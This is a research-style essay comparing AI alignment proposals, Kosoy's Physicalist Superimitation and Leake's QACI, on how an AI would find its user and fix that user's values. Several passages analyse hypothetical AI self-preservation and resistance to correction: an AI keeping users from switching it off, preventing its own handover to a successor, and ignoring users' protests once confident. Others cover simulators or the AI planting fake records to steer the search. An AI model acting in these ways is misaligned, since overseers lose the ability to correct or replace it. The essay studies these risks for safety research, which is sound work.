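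The designers could have G stop if it discards more than half of its total weight. This would catch the case in the table. It would also stop G whenever malign simulation hypotheses held most of the weight, even if the true hypothesis had survived, but stopping seems reasonable then too. A stopped AI is useless to the two people at the terminal, but it's much safer than one planning for a simulator.

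G could instead serve both people. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes an optional step in which possible users bargain, but each of those users comes from a different hypothesis, so the step doesn't help when two people are in the same one. Kosoy speculates that the design may not need to be extended to groups, because the AI could arrange cooperation among all the agents who could affect the creation of this AI or a similar one. That group would include most of the precursors, so the user would again have to share the AI with Ana, the stranger and the florist.

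### How deployed assistants assign the role

Companies that run AI assistants avoid this search by assigning the user's role in advance. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2026 version, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. In the version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier, the application, not the model, labels each message with its source. The "user" label covers messages from people, but it also serves as a catch-all for other data that a developer wants to give the model. When a developer builds an application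 on the model, the model cannot tell whether there is a separate end user. Two colleagues sharing a keyboard would send messages under the same label, and a logging program could too. The label is enough to decide which instructions take priority, but it identifies only a channel, so an AI that had to infer one person's wishes would still need to find the person using that channel.

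## From 2023: serving the user as they were before the AI

An AI that has identified its user still has to decide which version of them to serve, because people change, and an AI that talks to somebody every day is likely to be one of the causes. Kosoy's designs use causal order here too, so the AI serves the user as they were before it began to influence them.

Kosoy's 2022 outline briefly addressed the case where the AI modifies people. Only the people as they were before the modification count as precursors, so the AI can't change whom it serves by altering that person. A person whose brain the AI has rewired runs a different program, and whether the world runs that program depends on the AI's policy, as it does for D, the program that is satisfied with everything.

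Tamsin Leake, who summarized PreDCA the same year, described the user as an agent at a single instant before the AI exists. The AI may extrapolate from that agent to situations the person never met, but what the person does after that instant has no effect on the AI's goal. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy uses causality to find the cut-off, the point on the user's timeline where the AI's influence begins.

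### What belongs to the user's past

Under this rule, the AI uses the user's whole policy at launch, not just a record of what they did before then. That policy already includes a response to every argument they might meet years later. More than one program could represent the same person, and Kosoy expects to choose between them by description length. In Leake's summary, the AI picks the program that scores highest on g − K(U), the measure of agency.

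The rule takes away the AI's power to decide which of the user's possible responses count. Suppose a year of nightly prompts would turn the user into a keen gambler, and a year of country walks would turn them into a keen gardener. Both responses are part of the user's policy at launch, so the AI has to infer a utility function that explains both. An AI that learned only from the user's later behaviour would observe only the gambler or only the gardener, depending on how it had influenced them.

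The cut-off is less clear if the user predicted the AI's behavior before it was running. In Kosoy's theory, a computation can affect the world through someone's prediction of its result, as well as through output on a screen. If the user backed the project only after working out how G would answer some question, G's answer seems to have influenced them before anybody switched G on. A strict reading would put the cut-off at that prediction. The designers would have to choose between that and the launch date, which would be simpler and would probably work almost as well.

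### The steps in order

Kosoy called the 2023 proposal Physicalist Superimitation and has since renamed it Computational Superimitation. To superimitate an agent is to take its policy and pursue the same goals much better than it does. In the simplest version, the AI carries out the first four steps separately in each hypothesis:

1. List all the agents, using the bridge transform to find the running programs and the measure of agency to decide which of them are agents.
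2. Pick out the user from their causal relations with the AI.
3. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
4. Infer the user's utility function from the user's policy before the AI's influence began.
5. Choose the AI's own policy by its average success across the remaining hypotheses, judging each hypothesis by the wishes of its own user.

The second step selects the user, and the later steps can't correct a mistake made there. The third step checks only how many users there are. If the second step selected a monitoring model instead of a person, the fourth would infer a goal for it just as readily.

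Kosoy presents the list as a definition of what the AI should optimise, not as an algorithm. A practical AI would have to approximate it. Learning algorithms already do something similar in small problems, where they approach the best possible behaviour without updating a full list of hypotheses.

It is hard for an AI to do better than the user it imitates. Kosoy expects that the AI could infer the user's utility function almost perfectly only if the user were a perfect agent, which would leave the AI no room to improve. If the user is fallible, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully. So the AI needs some other advantage. Kosoy considers giving it extra sensors and extra ways to act, but finds that disappointing and prefers faster hardware that can also run computations the user can't.

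Before the 2025 bridge transform, the AI might have ignored a user's wish that certain computations, such as a simulation of someone in agony, never run.

Kosoy also suspects that averaging isn't the best way to combine the hypotheses, because it doesn't let the possible users trade with one another. An extended version infers each user's prior (their starting beliefs) and then has all the possible users strike a Nash bargain. The AI treats the policy from step 5 as a fallback and looks for the policy with the largest product of gains over it. Suppose the fallback gives two possible users 50 and 20, each on their own scale. A policy that gives them 60 and 30 has gains of 10 and 10, with a product of 100. One that gives them 75 and 22 has gains of 25 and 2, with a product of 50, so the AI picks the first. Unless the bargain also accounts for the probability of each hypothesis, an agent that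 the AI mistook for the user under a very unlikely hypothesis could have as much influence as the real user.

### What the AI would gain by changing the user

Suppose that before the AI is launched, the user prefers a flower garden to a gravel yard, which is much easier to lay. If the AI then spends a month persuading the user to prefer gravel, it gains nothing, because it still has to follow the earlier preference.

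Hibbard's dated preferences give the same protection, but updating them periodically leaves the AI a reason to stop people's values from drifting. Physicalist Superimitation fixes the user once, so it also removes that reason.

The AI might still have practical reasons to change the user. A user who no longer liked flowers could stop paying for the garden or switch the AI off, so making them like flowers again would protect the plan. The past-only rule doesn't remove this incentive. The AI would hold back only if the earlier user disliked manipulation enough and the AI had inferred this correctly.

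The rule protects a user from the AI that applies it but not from an earlier one, so replacing one AI with another also brings back Hibbard's problem. If the first AI starts in 2030 and its successor in 2032, the successor's cut-off is 2032, and the user's "past" includes two years of the first AI's influence. The first AI's goal is for the world to keep satisfying the user's 2030 wishes, so it has a reason to keep the user's values unchanged until the handover, or to prevent the handover.

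### When the user changes their mind

Suppose the user runs a river trust. Before the AI's launch, they want as many people as possible to enjoy fishing, and they believe stocking the river with young fish is the best way to do this. A year later, a survey shows that stocked fish soon die and that removing a weir would bring back wild ones. The user now wants the weir removed, and so does the AI, because the past-only rule fixes only the user's goal and the survey changed only their belief about how to achieve it.

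Under Kosoy's criterion, an AI is aligned if it does as well as possible by the user's utility function, judged by the user's own beliefs. Kosoy argues that this need not tie the AI to the user's errors about fish, because the AI can start from the same beliefs and then see more evidence. This leads it to a plan that the user would have chosen with the same evidence.

Another year passes, and the user comes to think that fishing is cruel and wants the river closed to anglers. They now care about something they didn't care about before, though they have learned no new facts about fish.

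| Outcome | Value to the user before launch | Value to the user now |
|---|---|---|
| River stays open to anglers | 10 | 1 |
| River closes to anglers | 2 | 9 |

The AI goes by the middle column, so it keeps the river open even though the one person it was built to serve wants it closed. If d is the extra value that the earlier user placed on the AI following their later wishes, closing the river scores 2 + d, so the AI closes it only if d is more than 8.

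Real changes of mind are rarely this easy to classify. The user might say they had "realised" fishing was cruel, and their policy at launch already included responding this way to whatever argument persuaded them. The AI could reasonably infer that the earlier user had cared about animals all along but hadn't yet thought it through. Kosoy discusses the broader possibility that a person's utility function varies over time, which might require extending the framework. Alternatively, a person's successive selves might cooperate so well that they effectively act as one agent. Kosoy would rather develop the simple model first and see where it fails.

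### Correction and lock-in

A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2022, Kosoy listed the lack of corrigibility among PreDCA's main weaknesses, because once the AI is confident that it has found and classified its precursors, it will defer to the users only as far as the inferred utility function requires. Kosoy thought good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could reduce the danger, but also doubted that the concept of corrigibility was clear enough for the problem to have a solution. In the 2023 article, Kosoy is more dismissive, calling corrigibility an unnatural concept that is hard to formalise and therefore hard to build, but allows that some weak versions might be feasible. One is the "Hippocratic principle", which Kosoy had hoped to combine with PreDCA to prevent catastrophic mistakes made out of ignorance.

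The lack of deference matters most when the AI has misread the user. Suppose it wrongly concludes that the earlier user wanted fish for the dinner table, and the user protests. People usually know what they used to want, so the protest is good evidence about what the user wanted before launch, and an AI that is still unsure should revise its view. But an AI that is already sure will attribute the protest to a change of mind and carry on, because under the past-only rule only the user's earlier wishes count.

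Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, raised the related worry of lock-in, where one set of values permanently shapes the future. Soto didn't expect a very narrow lock-in, because a typical user would want to leave many decisions to later generations. But Soto was concerned that an AI working from messy human behaviour might fail to separate the values that people broadly agree on from the quirks of one civilisation, some of which could have awful consequences if locked in.

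Kosoy replied that lock-in wasn't a meaningful concern. Soto took this to mean that Kosoy cares about satisfying present preferences, which may well include the flourishing of humanity, and not about some potential of the future that is independent of those preferences. Soto agreed but thought that most effective altruists, members of a movement for doing good as efficiently as possible, would not. Kosoy answered that most of them were confused about ethics.

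This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks the user ought to value an open future for its own sake, but it doesn't address Soto's point about quirks, the worry that the AI will get present preferences wrong. It also takes the user's standpoint on the day of the launch. Kosoy argues that someone choosing which AI to run would rationally choose one that serves their current utility function, which seems correct. But if the same person is shut out of a decision about their own river two years later, they have no such reason to be pleased with the choice.

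### When evidence about the past is missing or forged

The AI can't observe the past directly. A commenter on Soto's summary of PreDCA pointed out that the AI would have to rely on traces, such as a photograph of something the user did or the things in their house that they bought over the years. Somebody could destroy these traces or plant false ones.

Soto replied that the AI works out a history of the entire physical world and then looks at what the user did in it, rather than searching only for traces of the user. Soto added that tampering also leaves traces, which a sufficiently intelligent AI would find. The reader agreed that there would be traces but asked whether there would be enough, and whether anyone could bound how much the AI would recover. Blowing up many things at once might destroy more information than the AI could reconstruct from other evidence. Another participant was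 more hopeful about anyone with a large digital footprint, since the AI needs to understand the person's preferences but doesn't have to recreate their life in perfect detail.

Soto's default answer was that this is a problem of capability, since an AI that couldn't reconstruct the past would also have a poor grasp of the present and be easy to turn off. That doesn't follow, because predicting what happens next requires only information that still exists, while working out what happened before may require information that is gone. Two different pasts can lead to presents that no one can tell apart. An AI might therefore be very good at stopping people from turning it off and still be unable to tell which of two people its user used to be. Soto conceded something close to this, that PreDCA could be slightly more dangerous in very capable systems if physics makes it impossible to reconstruct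 the past efficiently.

Kosoy intends to use a learning algorithm that converges on the correct hypothesis with high probability, backed by a proof or at least a well-supported conjecture. Such a guarantee wouldn't settle this question, because no further observation can distinguish two hypotheses that differ only in a past that left no trace.

Losing evidence does less harm than forging it. Suppose the user's old letters would have shown whether they cared more about the river or about the woods, and a fire destroyed them. The AI gives each possibility a probability of 50% and considers three plans:

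| Plan | Value if the user cared about the river | Value if the user cared about the woods | Average at 50% each | Average at 90% river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything on the river | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Spend everything on the woods | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Split the money | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With the letters gone, the AI splits the money between the river and the woods, which is a decent result whichever one the user cared about. Suppose instead that somebody replaces the letters with forgeries, and the AI becomes 90% sure that the user cared about the river. It then spends everything on the river, and the user gets nothing if they actually cared about the woods.

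The AI would have no reason to forge the letters, because the user's past is already settled in each hypothesis and a forgery could change only the AI's information about it. This improves on designs that learn through a wire or a rating button, where the AI could raise its score by tampering with the signal. The forger would have to be somebody else who wanted to steer the AI. In most cases the best surviving evidence is the user's own brain, which changes a little with every conversation, including those with the AI.

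### QACI: a question that nobody asked

Leake's own proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), also relies on a person who is safely in the AI's past. It defines the goal as what that person would have written in reply to a question they never received, rather than inferring the goal from their behaviour.

In Leake's account, a user named Cindy sits down at a computer. A program generates a gigabyte of random data, which Leake calls the question, and shows it to her. She thinks for a day and sends back a file, which he calls the answer. The AI starts only after she has sent it. Its goal is the utility function that Cindy would have sent back if, instead of the random data, she had received the words "what should the utility function be?" followed by enough spaces to fill a gigabyte.

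The random data works as a set of coordinates for finding Cindy, though it contains no information about her. A name turns up in many places, but nobody will produce the same gigabyte of random data, which is 8 billion bits, by accident. By searching its world model for those bits, the AI can find a particular computer on a particular day, and the person who was using it.

A day is too short to write down everything that a person values, so Cindy may answer with a mathematical expression that refers to another interval, in which the question is her notes so far. On that second imagined day, Cindy reads the notes, adds to them and passes them on. This resembles the long deliberation in Christiano's 2012 design, but Christiano needed a record detailed enough to identify a model of the person. Leake's record has to identify only a place and a time, because the AI can learn about Cindy by any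 means, including scanning her brain.

### How QACI finds the record and swaps it

In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson write the search as a pair of programs. The first splits a state of the world into the record and everything else, and the second puts them back together. To pose a new question, one replaces the record with different data, keeps everything else the same, and has the second program build the altered world. That world then runs forward under the hypothesis's physics until an answer appears.

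Many pairs of programs might do this, so each pair gets a weight. The weight is higher if the programs are simple and if the altered world shares much of its past with the real one, and lower if the programs take a long time to run. The programs must also work for every possible record of the same length, which rules out a pair that merely contains a copy of the real record.

The design has its own test of what came first, which puts three records in order. Besides the question, the AI receives two other large files, one made before the question and one made after it but before launch. A hypothesis assigns a degree to which each state of the world is present in the future of each other state. The second file's state has to be more strongly present in the question's future than the question's state is in the second file's future. Unlike the precursor test, this test doesn't depend on whether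 anyone could have stopped the AI.

The imagined answer must also carry a signature, which a deliberately compute-intensive calculation produces from the answer and the new question. Suppose the search finds a backup copy of the random data that Cindy never opened. Replacing the backup changes nothing she sees, so no answer with the right signature appears, and that location contributes nothing. The heavy computation is probably meant to count against programs that manufacture a signed answer instead of finding one. Leake and Persson hope to define the calculation so that it rules this out, but haven't yet done so.

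### Finding a record compared with finding an agent

QACI doesn't need a list of agents, a measure of agency or a boundary around the user, so it avoids several of the errors possible in Kosoy's designs, but it introduces others.

| Situation | Selecting an agent | QACI |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague shares the keyboard | The AI finds two users and discards the true hypothesis | Whatever the two of them would send back sets the goal |
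| A coding tool is running nearby | The AI may take the tool for the user | The tool matters only if it writes or alters the answer |
| The user makes a slip | The AI can treat it as a small failure to pursue a simple goal | The slip may become part of the goal |
| A simulator wants control | It tries to be the only close agent in a false hypothesis | It plants records that are easier to find than the real one |

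Leake distinguishes innocent failures to locate the record from hostile ones. In an innocent failure, the programs don't capture what the designers had in mind, and swapping the record produces a garbled world. In a hostile one, somebody arranges their part of the universe so that the search finds their fake records instead. The faker could be a distant civilisation, or the AI itself trying to make its job easier. The order test helps against the AI, because the AI can make fakes only after it has started.

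Small differences in simplicity would greatly affect the weight. Under one of Leake and Persson's definitions, shortening a description by one bit multiplies its contribution to the weight by four. A fake that takes 10 fewer bits to locate would then outweigh the real record by about a million to one, other things being equal. To counter this, the search prioritizes the matching states closest to the record's expected time.

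The long chain of imagined days is another weakness. A reader asked what would happen if, millions of days in, a lorry hit Cindy while she was out walking, or she dropped a cup on the keyboard and sent gibberish. If each day has a one in a million chance of going badly wrong, the chance of a million days without a failure is about 37%. Leake suggests asking a thousand Cindys slightly different versions of each question and filtering out missing or garbled answers. This would deal with accidents like these, but Leake was less sure about ideas that spread from one day's notes to the next, or about somebody in an imagined world building a dangerous AI that took over the answer file.

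The AI also has to act before it has worked out what Cindy would say. Leake hopes that it would be careful in the meantime, because serious damage would conflict with almost any answer she might give. One reader doubted that this was enough, and another feared that the AI would be so cautious that it would never act.

QACI fixes the user's values at least as firmly as Physicalist Superimitation does, and Leake considers this desirable. But if Cindy wants the AI to follow her later views on fishing, she can say so in the answer, whereas Kosoy's user has to hope that the AI infers this from their policy.

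### More than one user

Kosoy's steps assume a single user, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves the extension to groups as an exercise for the reader. One simple extension would be to tell the AI how many users to expect. If the designers put two people at the terminal, the AI could discard every hypothesis that didn't contain exactly two users. The cut-off would also need care, because the AI might influence one user through another. Using the moment of launch as the cut-off for everybody would avoid this problem.

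Combining their wishes is harder, because utility functions inferred from behaviour have no common unit. Suppose one plan gives Ana a gain of 8 and Ben 2, and another gives Ana 4 and Ben 5, compared with the AI doing nothing. Adding up the gains favours the first plan, by 10 to 9. But Ben's numbers could just as well be twice as large, since doubling them doesn't change what he prefers. The totals would then be 12 and 14, favouring the second plan. A Nash bargain avoids this problem by choosing the plan with the largest product of gains. The products are 16 and 20 with the original numbers and 32 and 40 with the doubled ones, so it picks the second plan both times. A Nash bargain still needs a fallback, though. The single-user version provides one for Kosoy's bargain between hypotheses, but a group would have to agree on one.

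The article's footnote about cooperation among all the agents who could affect the AI's creation points to a very different solution. Kosoy calls this cooperation "superrational", meaning that agents who reason alike cooperate because each expects the others to reach the same conclusion. Suppose an engineer will approve the launch only if she expects the AI to treat her fairly. She will approve an AI whose policy is to treat such people fairly, but not one with a selfish policy. The AI therefore has its own reasons to look after the agents who could affect its creation, so nobody has to list them.

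This would probably leave out people whose behaviour never depended on what the AI would do, such as Ana's grandmother or a florist who had never heard of the project. Among the rest, it might reward the power to obstruct, since a colleague who threatened sabotage could get more than one who quietly did her job. Leake and Persson face a similar problem when they combine the answers from different possible locations of the record. They consider simple averaging and a form of bargaining meant to weaken threats, and leave the choice open. For groups of people, Leake suggests running many intervals with different users, perhaps letting them talk to one another by video.

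Some psychological theories describe a single person's mind as several agents. An AI that detected these agents separately would find more than one user and reject the true hypothesis. Kosoy replies that the agents may cooperate closely enough to behave as one, and gives the same answer for people whose values shift over time.

### No complete definition, proof or test

User selection remains an informal proposal. In 2023, Kosoy described all of Physicalist Superimitation as informal, and wrote only that the underlying theory "seems" to have a natural notion of causality. Kosoy planned to give the alignment proposal second priority until most of the general theory of agents was finished. The next step would be a toy model with exact mathematics and completely unrealistic assumptions, such as unlimited computing power. The model after that would be realistic enough for some utopian scenario,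 such as one where all other AI research stopped for 100 years, and only the last stage would produce a working system.

Kosoy reviewed the agenda's progress around the end of 2024. It included new results on quantum mechanics, linear bandits (a type of decision problem), bargaining between agents, and the time that computations take, as well as a proposed fix for the monotonicity principle. Later papers covered learners that may give several answers at once and guarantees for decisions under Knightian uncertainty. An April 2026 paper that builds on the agenda is about predicting sequences. This is mostly work on the foundations, as the plan intended. None of it gives a complete formal definition of the user, a proof that the selection rule finds the right person, or an experiment in which a program tries to find the user. The toy implementation of *Finding Goals in the World Model* didn't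 test selection either.

QACI is more fully worked out on paper. Leake and Persson state the whole goal in mathematical notation and think they have filled in most of the critical details. But some of the central parts, including the signature calculation, are still lists of requirements. Leake and Persson also assume an AI that is good at finding high-scoring actions, and they don't prove that the search finds the real record. Leake has suggested that researchers could test the search to some extent.

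One could also test Kosoy's rule in the small world of Ana, Ben and Cy by adding a person who replies to the screen and a logging program that replies faster. The test would show whether the whole selection rule picks the person.
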